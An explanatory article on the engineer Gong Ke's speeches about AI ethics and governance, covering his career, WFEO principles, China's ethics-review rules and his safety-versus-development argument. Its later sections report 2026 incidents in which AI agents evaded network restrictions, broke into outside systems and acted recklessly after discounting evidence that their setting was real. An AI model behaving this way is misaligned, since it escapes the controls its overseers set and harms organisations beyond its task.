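# Gong Ke's speeches on AI ethics and governance

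## Who Gong Ke is and what record exists of his talks

Gong Ke (龚克, born in Beijing in 1955) is a Chinese electronic engineer and former university president. He speaks regularly, in China and abroad, on AI ethics and on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards, codes and institutions through which people steer how AI is developed and used. He directs a research institute on AI strategy in Tianjin, and from 2019 to 2021 he was president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO), the international body of national engineering associations. In his talks, he repeatedly argues that ethics is part of an engineer's job, that safety and development belong together, that the purpose of AI is to serve sustainable development, and that global rules should centre on the United Nations.

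### Career

Gong came to AI from radio engineering. He worked in a state-owned factory from 1970 to 1978, earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering at the Beijing Institute of Technology in 1982, and finished a doctorate at Graz University of Technology in Austria in 1986. The next year he joined Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to a Tsinghua biography, he headed its electronic engineering department, its aerospace research centre and a state laboratory on microwave and digital communications, and then served as vice president for research and strategic planning from 1999 to 2006. He then ran Tianjin University from 2006 to 2011 and Nankai University from 2011 to 2018.

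His best-known technical work is in wireless communications. The World Economic Forum's profile *Gong Ke* credits him with leading the drafting of China's wireless transmission standard for digital television and the research on an experimental microsatellite. It also lists a state prize for invention and another for defence science. Neither biography mentions research in machine learning. He is therefore a well-informed outsider on the inner workings of large language models, but he has first-hand experience of writing a technical standard and getting a whole country to use it. That experience is relevant to his argument that ethical principles need standards and test methods behind them.

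He has also held political posts. He joined the Chinese Communist Party in November 1981, sat in the 11th and 12th National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was an alternate member of the Party's 18th Central Committee (2012 to 2017). Alternates attend the committee's full meetings but do not vote. The presidency of Tianjin University carries vice-ministerial rank. His father, Gong Yuzhi, was a Party theorist. Even so, in 2015, while president of Nankai, he opposed calls to "purify" and "rectify" university faculty and compared them to the Anti-Rightist Campaign of the 1950s and the Cultural Revolution.

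Gong served on the Scientific Advisory Board to the UN Secretary-General from 2013 or 2014 to 2017. Caixin's *财新亚洲愿景论坛2024*, a bilingual speaker page for a forum held by the Beijing business news group, gives the starting year as 2014 in English and 2013 in Chinese. The board advised on science in general, and his past post there gives him no standing in the UN's present work on AI. The same page lists a domestic advisory role closer to the subject, as chair of an Education Ministry committee on postgraduate AI education.

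Gong's newest international office is chair of the governing board of UNESCO's International Institute for STEM Education (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The board elected him at its first meeting, in Shanghai on 14 May 2026. According to WFEO's *UNESCO International Institute for STEM Education (IISTEM) Holds First Governing Board Meeting*, UNESCO set up the institute in September 2025. Eleven of the board's members come through UNESCO's own procedures, and one more represents the Shanghai city government. Gong's duties as chair concern education, and at that meeting he led the board's review of the institute's medium-term strategy and its discussions of the work plan and budget.

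### The Institute, WFEO and WAIC

Chinese media most often identify Gong as executive director (some English texts say "executive president") of the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, hereafter the Institute. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government founded it in 2017. Its name echoes that of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued the same year. Biographies of Gong sometimes place the Institute under Nankai University, which hosts it, and sometimes under the Academy, which co-founded it. The Institute studies strategy and does not build AI systems.

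National engineering associations founded WFEO in 1968 under UNESCO's auspices. It can publish principles, as it did for AI and big data, but it cannot discipline engineers who ignore them, so it relies on persuasion. Gong was its first Chinese president. He still sits on its Executive Council and chairs the task force for its Engineering Capacity Building for Africa Programme. Capacity building, a phrase he uses often in his talks, means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to develop and use a technology themselves.

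In July 2026, Gong Ke appeared at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held yearly in Shanghai. Tsinghua University's *China's vision for global AI governance* describes the conference's growth from a technology exhibition into an important international platform. WAIC still includes an exhibition. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language outlet, counted more than 800 exhibitors in 2025, alongside around 1,200 representatives from 30 countries. Premier Li Qiang used that year's opening ceremony to propose a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the conference now includes a high-level diplomatic meeting on global AI governance.

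The conference's political profile rose again in 2026. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the opening of the conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July, and the guests included the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment on Xi's speech from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it one of his most significant public interventions on AI. It was also Xi's first in-person appearance at WAIC. Gong spoke well away from the opening ceremony, at an academic forum at ShanghaiTech University on AI, the economy and "human alignment". The only other speaker named in the press coverage was the philosopher Tong Shijun.

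### The main talks and texts

- 2021: a panel on the ethics of new technologies, which a Chinese science journal printed as 沈, 龚 and colleagues (2021), in *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题*; edited text, in Chinese.
- June 2022: a dialogue on engineers' accountability, I4ADA's *Prof. Dr. Gong ke* (2022), from the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age; a web page in English that lists the questions and prints no answers.
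- September 2024: a speech in Singapore at the forum for which Caixin made its speaker page; the page has a biography and nothing of the speech.
- February 2025: remarks on AI for science, in China Daily's *Gong Ke* (2025); two short paragraphs of paraphrase, in English.
- 29 June 2026: an article under his own name on AI and the green economy, Caixin's *绿色智能经济* (2026); opening paragraphs before a paywall, in Chinese.
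- July 2026: the WAIC talk, in 吕 (2026), in *学者论道AI浪潮*; a paraphrase with short quotations, in Chinese, by Lü Qian (吕倩) of the business outlet Yicai.
- 20 July 2026: an interview with the Global Times, Lin and Chen (2026), in *From digital to embodied intelligence*; edited questions and answers, in English.
- 28 October 2026: an interview with Caixin's Xu Luyi, Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026); headline, summary line and two opening paragraphs before a paywall, in Chinese.

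### How close the records come to his words

None of these is a verbatim transcript. The fullest record of him answering questions is the Global Times interview, which his Institute reposted three days later as Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies' *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026), with a Chinese summary above the English text. Because he directs the Institute, the repost is decent evidence that he accepts the text. The repost doesn't show whether he answered in English or the newspaper translated his answers, so an argument that depends on one English word in the interview would be weak.

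The Global Times interview makes several of the same points, in the same order, as 吕's report of the WAIC talk. In both accounts, Gong says that older AI could answer questions, look things up and draft text, while newer AI acts in the physical world, where it can do something wrong, which is worse than saying something wrong. He then calls human mastery of such systems the biggest challenge of the moment. Two news organisations, one Chinese-language and one English-language, published these points within three days of each other. He presumably spoke from the same prepared material both times, and one can attribute the substance to him with some confidence.

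The Yicai report paraphrases Gong, so some of its details may not be his. It says he attributed the jump in ability that came with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to its parameters reaching a scale close to that of the synapses in the human brain. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, but estimates for its synapses usually start at around 100 trillion, several hundred times the number of parameters. Either Gong or the reporter seems to have confused synapses with neurons, and we can't tell which from a paraphrase. The report also ends by linking Gong and Tong Shijun through the idea of rules for the outer world and dignity for the inner one, a framing that is Lü's rather than Gong's.

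The printed version of the 2021 panel was also edited. The moderator was Harry Shum (沈向洋), a computer scientist and former Microsoft executive, and Gong speaks four times. The journal put a one-line summary before nearly every contribution. One summary, that a global code of conduct for contested new technologies is achievable, appears twice. It fits the remarks of the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, but not those of Gong, who was discussing a document on scientific freedom and responsibility that the International Science Council was then preparing. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi is listed as a guest but has no lines. The paragraphs under Gong's name are probably a fair condensation of what he said, but the editors wrote the summary lines above them.

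The two Caixin pieces from 2026 are behind a paywall. The June article is the only text in the list that Gong signed as author, and its free opening is in the first person, so the thesis is clearly his. Unless an editor introduced it, so is a small error: the article gives the UN 196 member states, while the Global Times interview has the correct 193. Caixin filed the article among its events at the 2026 Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in China, and it may well have begun as remarks there. The rest of the argument is freely available only in a summary attached to the English edition, Caixin Global's *The AI Revolution Must Go Green to Survive* (2026). The summary is labelled "AI generated, for reference only". It follows the article paragraph by paragraph and is good enough to show which proposals Gong makes, but I would not rely on it for his exact figures or for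 how strongly he put a point.

The October interview needs the most care because its headline is the most quotable line in the list: AI development must go together with safety, and not developing is the greatest insecurity. Those words are not in quotation marks. In the opening paragraphs, Caixin paraphrases a milder view, that one cannot demand absolute safety and stop moving, and that the key lies in agile governance (rules that regulators revise quickly as a technology changes) and in building ethical norms into engineering design. Until the full text is open, only the milder view should be attributed to Gong. The reporter also mentions, as background, a letter of 13 October in which about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to coordinate safeguards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The opening doesn't include Gong's opinion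 of the letter.

China Daily's 2025 item gives even less detail. It says that he "recently discussed" AI for science, but names no occasion and quotes nothing. It identifies him as an adviser to the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include two Chinese state internet bodies as well as Alibaba and Tencent. It also reports him as saying that AI development is a step towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (17 goals that member states adopted in 2015 for 2030), not an end in itself. The item appeared well over a year before the articles and interviews of 2026.

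### Engineer, adviser or official voice

Gong is an establishment figure with a long Party career, and a national academy and a city government created his institute. He is not a government spokesman, however, and the biographies list no current ministry post for him. How closely a given statement reflects the state's views depends a good deal on where he made it.

The Global Times interview is one of the more official records. The newspaper belongs to the People's Daily group, which is part of the Party press, and it ran the interview in a series on the significance of four global initiatives proposed by Xi. Some of the questions are leading. One starts from the premise that "a small number of countries are seeking to dominate global AI development"; Gong does not take up the accusation and talks about gaps in infrastructure and skills instead. But he repeats the questions Xi had asked at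 the opening of WAIC days earlier, beginning with "How to get along with thinking machines?", and goes through Xi's four main points in order. He tells Lin and Chen that at the UN meetings in Geneva that July "we laid out our core policy positions", where "we" can only mean China. 吕 confirms that he had just come from Geneva, though neither account gives the capacity in which he went.

His roles can overlap. In the same interview, he says that "we" support WFEO's plan to strengthen African engineering, as an example of China's help to developing countries. He chairs the task force for that programme, so he is describing his country's support for his own project. This isn't improper, and he presumably knows the programme better than anyone else in the conversation, but a reader would want a third party's view of how well it works.

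Elsewhere he sounds more as if he is speaking for himself. In the June article he states "my core view" and argues for it. On the 2021 panel, as president of WFEO, he pointed out that some countries put data protection first while some developing countries want data opened up before there is anything to protect, and he did not identify China with either side. At WAIC he told his audience that AI technology is not a bubble but that parts of the industry are showing signs of one, which a promoter would be unlikely to volunteer at a trade show.

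None of the publicly available texts contains a criticism of Chinese AI policy, and his views are close to the government's. He may have reached most of these positions independently, after decades in Chinese engineering and in UN-linked bodies, and people in his position help to form official policy as well as repeat it. But the closeness of his views to the government's limits what his statements can prove. When he says that ethical norms belong in the design of a system, he is giving a professional judgement that can be assessed on engineering grounds. His statement that countries of the Global South have responded strongly to China's proposed AI organisation is advocacy, and the evidence for it has to come from those countries.

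## Ethics as part of engineering work

On the 2021 panel, Gong sorted the ethical problems of new technology into three kinds. The first was risk that nobody can yet control. His example was gene editing, which may cure disease but whose effects on a person's future body scientists largely don't understand. The second was infringement of rights, as when AI systems use personal data, and he asked how society should weigh that harm against the benefits. The third was responsibility, such as who is answerable when a driverless car goes wrong. He said there are also many "social risks", which he did not classify.

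### A driverless car under the three headings

Gong used the car only as an example of unclear responsibility, but it raises all three problems.

The first concern is control. The neural network that recognises objects for the car can fail on scenes unlike those in its training data. The survey *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) cites a fatal crash in China in which a Tesla's Autopilot failed to identify a road-sweeping truck. It also describes how an attacker could make the network overlook pedestrians by altering an image of a street crossing too slightly for a person to notice. No set of tests can cover every such alteration. This loss of control is still milder than in gene editing, because a manufacturer can recall a car or update its software, but nobody can recall an altered gene once a child has inherited it.

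The car's cameras also film pedestrians who never agreed to it. Deleting the footage quickly would protect their privacy, but after a crash, investigators need the footage to work out what the car detected. Stronger privacy can therefore make responsibility harder to trace, and a list of separate problems doesn't show this conflict.

Chinese law has begun to assign responsibility according to who or what is driving. Drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving even after they switch on assisted driving, under five guiding cases that the Supreme People's Court published in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading that August, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while a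 car's autonomous function is on, as Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer would have a defence but would have to prove it. Cars with only driver assistance, and autonomous cars whose self-driving function is off, would stay under the ordinary rules, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). The clause on violations covers only part of Gong's question, since a car can injure someone without breaking a traffic rule.

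Sorting the problems this way is useful because each needs a different remedy: better testing for control, data-protection law for privacy, and liability law for responsibility. But even if the car drives faultlessly, keeps no footage it shouldn't, and has a manufacturer that accepts liability, taxi drivers may still lose their jobs and the service may run only in rich districts. Gong's "social risks" presumably include these problems, but they are too large to leave in a catch-all category.

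Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, wrote about medical AI in China Science Daily in August 2026. He divided its risks into technical, social-distribution, and moral and institutional ones, and argued that people should deal with them together. *Promoting Responsible AI innovation for Sustainable Development*, an undated set of slides that Gong presented for WFEO, has a wider list that includes data infringement, information monopolies, prejudice, growing inequality and AI weapons. The slides are a better guide to what worries him than the panel's short list.

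### The WFEO principles

WFEO released seven principles on big data and AI on 4 March 2020, the first World Engineering Day. Gong dates them to 2019 in the printed panel, but this must be a slip by him or the editors. Peng (2020), in *Big Data and AI Principles in Engineering*, dated the launch slides 4 March 2020 and cited a European Union white paper from the month before.

Peng Jing chaired the working group that drafted the text, under WFEO's committee on innovative technologies. Gong, then WFEO's president, sat on its three-person advisory board, so he contributed to the principles but didn't write them himself. The other members came from universities, engineering societies and Microsoft, and from countries as far apart as Serbia, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Australia. Over a year, the group ran three rounds of surveys and received comments from more than 40 organisations and experts, according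 to WFEO's *Promoting responsible conduct of Big Data and AI innovation and application*. That is a limited consultation for a body that, according to a presentation on its website (Vasoya, 2025), represents over 30 million engineers. The same presentation still cites the seven principles five years later.

WFEO's *Big Data and AI Principles in Engineering* asks engineers to treat the sustainable development of humanity and the planet as the main measure of success, and to follow these principles:

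1. Good for humanity and its environment: respect human dignity, autonomy and rights, and protect cultural continuity and ecological diversity.
2. Inclusiveness, fairness, public awareness and empowerment: involve vulnerable groups, reduce bias in datasets, and help people deal with disruptions such as job loss.
3. Opening and sharing while respecting privacy and data integrity: share data promptly and fully, but use private data only with notice and informed consent.
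4. Transparency: make data traceable and a system's decisions explicable, and tell people what the system can't do.
5. Accountability: obey laws and technical standards, and keep responsibility traceable both before and after deployment.
6. Peace, safety and security: look for risks to life and property, and test thoroughly in real-world conditions.
7. Collaboration: work across disciplines, industries and countries.

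These cover some of what the three kinds of problem leave out, such as bias and lost jobs. On accountability, the English text says that engineers answer to "indirect users and third parties" as well as to customers. The shorter Chinese version mentions only earning the trust of society as a whole. The English wording is clearly better for a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, though neither version specifies who pays.

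Gong chose the third principle to explain on the panel. He said that WFEO had compared the principles of many universities and countries and found them very similar, but that countries at different stages of development still disagreed over whether to protect data or open it first. WFEO put both demands into the text because, in his view, ethics belongs to all of humanity and shouldn't protect only one part of it.

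This principle settles the easy cases. Strain gauge readings from a bridge aren't private, so engineers should share them. A patient's named medical record is private, so they need consent. Cases in between are harder. Suppose a country with few digital records wants to open 20 years of hospital scans to developers, with the names removed. Many of the patients are dead or untraceable, and someone with enough other information might still identify a few of them. Under the principle, the hospital should share fully and safeguard privacy, but there is no definition of private data, no rule for which duty takes priority, and no one named to decide. The text records the disagreement over such cases without resolving it, in wording that both sides could sign.

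Federated learning can narrow the gap. In this method, several institutions train one model together while each keeps its own data and shares only updates to the model. Wu and colleagues present it as a lawful way to work around the problem of scattered data, and note that online financial institutions in China were increasingly adopting it. Two hospitals could get much of the benefit of sharing scans without handing any over, although the updates can leak some information about the scans. But the method helps institutions that already have data and computers, so it offers little to a country that complains of having neither.

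### From the 2020 survey to compulsory review

The survey shows what Gong and his co-authors thought engineers could do about ethics at the end of 2019. Its Chinese examples are three sets of principles, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the technology company Tencent and a national expert committee. The committee's text, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English, has eight principles. One of them, shared responsibility, calls for a mechanism to clarify the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries. Gong raised the same question about driverless cars, and the principle leaves it open. Researchers at the Beijing academy had also compared more than 20 sets of principles and found five recurring demands: privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness.

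Wu and colleagues argue that to meet those demands, engineers need "governance technology", meaning technical tools for upholding ethical principles. Federated learning is one such tool. Adversarial testing feeds a system hostile inputs to see whether it fails. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a network will meet a specification for every possible input. Provenance tools record which data, model and decision steps led to a result, so that an auditor can reconstruct an accident.

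According to the survey, these tools were not ready for widespread commercial use, and verification methods could not handle the size of modern networks. The main international conference on fairness in AI was not well known among Chinese AI researchers, and Chinese scholars in computing, philosophy, law and sociology mostly worked separately. Some of the survey's technical judgements are now out of date. Wu and colleagues thought that deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, was far from usable outside games, but developers now routinely use it to train language models.

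Wu and colleagues also expected regulations and standards to follow, and in China they have. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a consultation on AI ethics review in August 2025 and, with nine other bodies, issued trial Measures dated 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an unofficial English translation. The leader of a project that may pose ethical risks must apply to the organisation's own ethics committee or an outside service centre before starting it. The application must describe the algorithms, the data sources, the likely ethical risks and an emergency plan. The reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, and they must review it again,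 generally at least once a year.

Certain projects also need a second review, by a group of experts that a government department organises. Such projects include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. Driverless cars seem to belong in this category.

Reviewers apply six criteria. Three correspond closely to Gong's three kinds of problem: whether people can control the system, whether it protects privacy, and whether records make responsibility traceable. The other three are human well-being, fairness and transparency. A committee that follows the Measures must therefore also ask whether a project has social value, which Gong's list does not cover.

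The Measures refer back to the general ethics review rules of 2023, which require an organisation to set up a committee only if its research touches ethically sensitive fields. This duty is narrower than the one described in Geopolitechs' commentary, which says that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have a committee.

Practice is at an early stage. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Beijing News reported that by late August the ministry was organising ethics review in several cities and said China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards. That figure includes AI standards of every kind, so it gives little indication of how many concern ethics.

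### From principle to product

On the 2021 panel, Gong said that governance depends on a way of reaching agreement, and so on open dialogue, which should identify the most urgent problems that countries share. Solutions come next, and from an engineer's point of view they require technical means of upholding the principles, along with standards and methods of testing. The WFEO slides give a fuller sequence for putting principles into practice: agree on the principles; work out how to turn them into policies, rules and laws; set technical standards that embed ethical requirements in AI systems and make them testable; and educate the people who design, make, sell and use AI. Unlike his panel remarks, the slides explicitly include law.

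His call in October 2026 to build ethical norms into engineering design, reported by Caixin, continues this line of thought, as does his remark in the same interview that AI is both technical and social. The 2020 survey attributes that idea to the state's 2017 AI plan. It also explains what building ethics in would involve. Designers turn a principle into a software specification when they define the task. Engineers then check the training data for errors and bias, train the model to the specification and test it. A model that fails is redesigned, and one that passes is monitored after release.

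This works well for some norms, such as the norm that a car must not endanger others when nobody is in control of it. Level 3 cars drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. China's draft rules apply the norm to these cars by requiring that they be able to move out of the way of traffic and stop if the driver doesn't respond, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). An inspector can check this on a test track.

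Fairness is much harder to specify. Wu and colleagues list several mathematical definitions of it and concede that some are incompatible. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants from one district would repay, and 30 of 100 from another. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve those 60 and 30. This satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but violates demographic parity, because the approval rates differ. To equalise the rates, the lender must refuse people who would repay or lend to people who won't. An engineer can build in either rule, but choosing between them means deciding what a lender owes its applicants, and engineering training doesn't qualify anyone to decide that alone.

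Another objection is that principles change little if nobody enforces them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who also spoke on the 2021 panel, offered some evidence for this from gene editing. He said the old method, in which a group of eminent Western scientists met and issued a declaration for everyone to follow, had stopped working. The field had grown from 7 papers in 2012 to 2,750 in 2018, with more than 36,000 authors in 92 countries. When his team asked authors about the 60 or more declarations on gene editing, 40% had never heard of them and only 20% had really studied them. Few people returned the questionnaire, and those who did were probably more interested in ethics than the rest, so actual awareness may be lower. The survey didn't measure whether authors who knew the declarations followed them. But a rule that 40% of its audience has never heard of can't have much effect, and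 WFEO's principles, with their 40-odd responses and no penalties, seem open to the same criticism.

Gong's best answer is the third step in his slides. A declaration can influence only researchers who know about it, but a test applies to a product regardless of what its designer has read. If a car must pass a test of pulling over safely before it can be sold, an engineer who has never heard of WFEO must still make it do so. On this reading, principles are a basis for standards, and nobody should expect them to achieve much by themselves.

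I think that is a good reply, but it shifts the burden to whoever enforces the standard. Gong's success with the digital television standard may be a misleading precedent. Manufacturers comply with that standard without an inspector because a television that doesn't follow it shows no picture, whereas a biased loan model still works well for the lender.

China's Measures supply some of the missing compulsion, but they set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws on matters such as data security and personal information. The first review usually takes place inside the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, speaking about medical research in China Science Daily, said that ethics committees vary widely in competence and warned researchers against complying in form only. Counts of standards and pilot cities can't show whether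 AI review avoids these faults. It would be far more informative to know how many projects the committees have rejected or sent back, and why.

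## Safety, development and human control of AI

Tests and ethics reviews lower the risks of an AI system but never remove them all. Gong's answer to the risk that remains, in his October 2026 interview with Caixin, is to go on developing AI and to govern it along the way. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI is a social thing as well as a technical tool. (Caixin's opening paragraphs paraphrase him to this effect.)
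2. Nobody can make AI absolutely safe. (Implied by his remark that one shouldn't demand absolute safety and come to a halt.)
3. Agile governance, ethical norms in engineering design, and monitoring over a system's whole life can deal with the safety problems of large models. (In the opening, which doesn't say how well they would work.)
4. Not developing AI would do more harm than the risks left over. (Missing from the opening and supplied here, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it.)
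5. Therefore, not developing AI is the greatest insecurity. (In the headline only.)

Without the comparison in step 4, the argument supports only the conclusion that imperfect safety isn't by itself a reason to stop. Few people would disagree, since people don't demand absolute safety from cars or medicines either.

### Where the premises come from

The description of AI as both "technical and social" is official language. In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council told officials to grasp these "dual attributes" by promoting research and applications as far as possible while also anticipating the challenges, so that encouragement and regulation went together. Gong follows the same reasoning nine years later when he argues from AI's dual nature that it should be developed and governed at the same time.

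The pairing has substance, though, because no test before release can cover all the effects of a language model. An engineer can check a bridge design against known loads before anyone drives across, but a model's effects depend on what millions of people do with it, and their habits change after its release. This is a good reason to keep monitoring but a weaker reason to go ahead, because a harm that appears only after release has already reached someone.

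The missing premise may come from Chinese history. Gong told Lin and Chen that China "once missed the Industrial Revolution" and that this led to backwardness and foreign aggression. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both the safety of a machine and the security of a nation, so the headline could mean that a country without AI is vulnerable to countries that have it. But Gong made that remark about China's role in the world, and the link to the October interview is conjecture. He might equally have been thinking of the benefits people would lose without AI. A photo caption in his June article for Caixin, probably written by an editor, calls AI an opportunity provided that it is safe, reliable and trustworthy, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

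The historical argument also has a gap. Missing the Industrial Revolution was harmful because other countries didn't miss it. If all the leading countries slowed down together, none would fall behind. In Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026), Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, accepts that when one country stops, another will catch up. But he concludes that countries need joint supervision, because nobody can rely on self-restraint, and that national interests should give way when human survival is at risk.

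There are also options between developing AI and not developing it, such as slowing or pausing the work. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed an open letter calling for tools that could slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). OpenAI went further in late September, suspending training of its newest model after its agents used a flaw to get round network restrictions and reach outside chatbots, as Science and Technology Daily's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) reports.

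OpenAI's pause looks like reasonable governance, because the company found a fault and stopped. Gong's milder wording allows for this, since stopping over a known fault isn't the same as demanding absolute safety, but the headline leaves much less room for it. Caixin's editors took a position near his in *与其呼吁减速 不如严守AI安全底线* (2026), preferring a firm safety bottom line to calls for a slowdown. They argued that a careful framework gives developers room for error now and greater potential later. Enforcing a bottom line still requires someone to stop when a system crosses it.

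### Agile governance

Gong didn't invent agile governance. One of its architects in China is Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who reported the survey on gene-editing declarations. In Sinica's *Agile Governance*, a podcast episode recorded at the 2026 Summer Davos, he discusses the "pacing problem", the widening gap between the speed of AI and the speed of regulation. In 2019, the national expert committee on AI governance made agile governance the last of its eight principles. The committee asked for prompt discovery of risks, governance throughout the life of AI products, and continuing research into the risks of more advanced future AI. Gong's October remarks closely match the first two requests, but the published opening doesn't mention the third.

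Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft discharge letters. Under a fixed rule, a regulator would set the requirements and certify the model once. Under agile governance, the hospital would start with one ward, check the drafts against patients' records and log the errors. If the model kept omitting drug doses, the developer would withdraw that function, and the regulator would require other hospitals to test for the same fault. The approach works here because each mistake is small and visible, and a doctor can correct it before the patient goes home.

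It works much less well when a single mistake is large or when the harm spreads before anyone notices. China's trial Measures on ethics review generally require a repeat review at least once a year. That may be often enough for a product that changes slowly, but a software agent may need only hours to break into a network.

Quick revision can also loosen rules. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that would have made providers responsible for the truth of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. It also exempted developers who don't offer their service to the public in China. Companies had good reasons to want both changes, but the exemption covers the stage at which the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred, in American laboratories. The later ethics Measures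 do cover research projects. Gong's "whole life" is the better standard, if it includes training and testing as well as use.

### A productive force with a human history

At WAIC in July 2026, Gong opened with what he called "our" basic position, that AI is an advanced productive force. In Marxist theory, productive forces are the tools, skills and knowledge with which people make things, and relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and work around them. When the forces advance, the relations have to change as well. In 吕's account, Gong applied this idea to industry, saying that developers should keep improving the technology and fit it better to real workplaces, while companies should reorganise themselves to use it on a large scale.

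Gong told Lin and Chen that the industrial revolution amplified human physical strength, whereas the information revolution amplifies cognition. This framework directs attention to adoption, which is useful in a factory that has bought software nobody uses. But Gong's account of the relations of production, at least as the press reported it, covers only how companies organise themselves. Marx would have asked who owns the machines and who gets the gains, and those questions are at least as pressing for AI. The framework also treats AI as an instrument from the start, so it excludes a possibility that the philosopher Tong Shijun raised at the same forum, that AI development might produce another kind of civilisation, one surpassing humanity.

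Gong then discussed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where young researchers from mathematics, electronics, psychology and other fields founded AI as a discipline. He argued that the 70 years since then are a history of human innovation, not of AI's self-evolution, so the most important strategy is to train excellent people. He is right about the history, but it doesn't settle what happens next. The 1,134 signatories of the July letter were concerned with AI development that needs fewer people.

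Besides the mistaken comparison with the brain's synapses, 吕 reports two sets of figures from the talk, and they vary in accuracy:

- **AlexNet.** Gong reportedly said that Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate in image recognition from 25% to 15% in 2012. This is close. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), gave 15.3% for their entry and 26.2% for the runner-up. An error meant that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.
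- **GPT-3.** The report has accuracy on four-option questions leaping from 25%, which is guessing, to over 70% once models reached GPT-3's scale. No test is named. On the best-known test of this kind, Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), found that smaller versions of GPT-3 scored around 25% and the largest 43.9%. Models passed 70% only about two years later.

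Gong or the reporter may have combined two years of progress in the GPT-3 figure. There was a real jump, but how sharp it looks depends partly on how it is measured. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps become gradual improvement under a scoring method that gives partial credit. This doesn't weaken Gong's case on safety. According to the AI-generated summary of Gong (2024), in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, he expects that advances in intelligence won't come from larger models alone.

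### Saying wrong and doing wrong

Gong warned at WAIC that AI doing something wrong is worse than AI saying something wrong. This warning depends on the distinction between information AI and embodied AI, which acts through robots, vehicles or other machines. He also said that people must get better at steering AI as it becomes stronger.

Events in 2026 support the warning but not where he draws the line. During tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, software agents with no physical bodies broke into the real systems of outside organisations, as The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports.

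It would be better to distinguish systems that only give a person something to read from systems that can act, whether by running code, sending messages, spending money or moving an arm. A body makes some harms more direct, such as a crushed hand, but a robot is in one place and someone nearby can cut the power. A software agent can act on computers in several countries at once, and the people it harms may not know it exists. An inspector applying Gong's distinction literally might put strict controls on a robot arm bolted behind a fence while treating the agent as a source of flawed text.

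Gong may not intend such a strict distinction. He told Lin and Chen that one benefit of embodied AI was assistants that support people's work around the clock, and many of those are only software. Other Chinese engineers had already discussed the subject. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering addressed the risks of AI agents that spring in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

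The Chinese verb for "steering", *jiayu* (驾驭), originally referred to driving horses, and it implies that control depends on the driver's skill. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic traced its own 2026 incidents partly to a misconfiguration that left test systems connected to the internet. But it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. More skilled operators would have prevented the misconfiguration and limited the damage from the models' behaviour, but they wouldn't have corrected the misalignment.

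Zhang Hongjiang gave Yicai a more helpful division of the risks: people may misuse a model, someone may design one with malice, or a model designed without malice may cause unexpected damage while carrying out its task. He fears the third most. In Beijing in 2024, he, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others agreed on five red lines for AI, covering autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with making weapons, cyberattacks and deception. After OpenAI's agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, he worried that AI had already crossed some of these lines.

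### The open letter of October 2026

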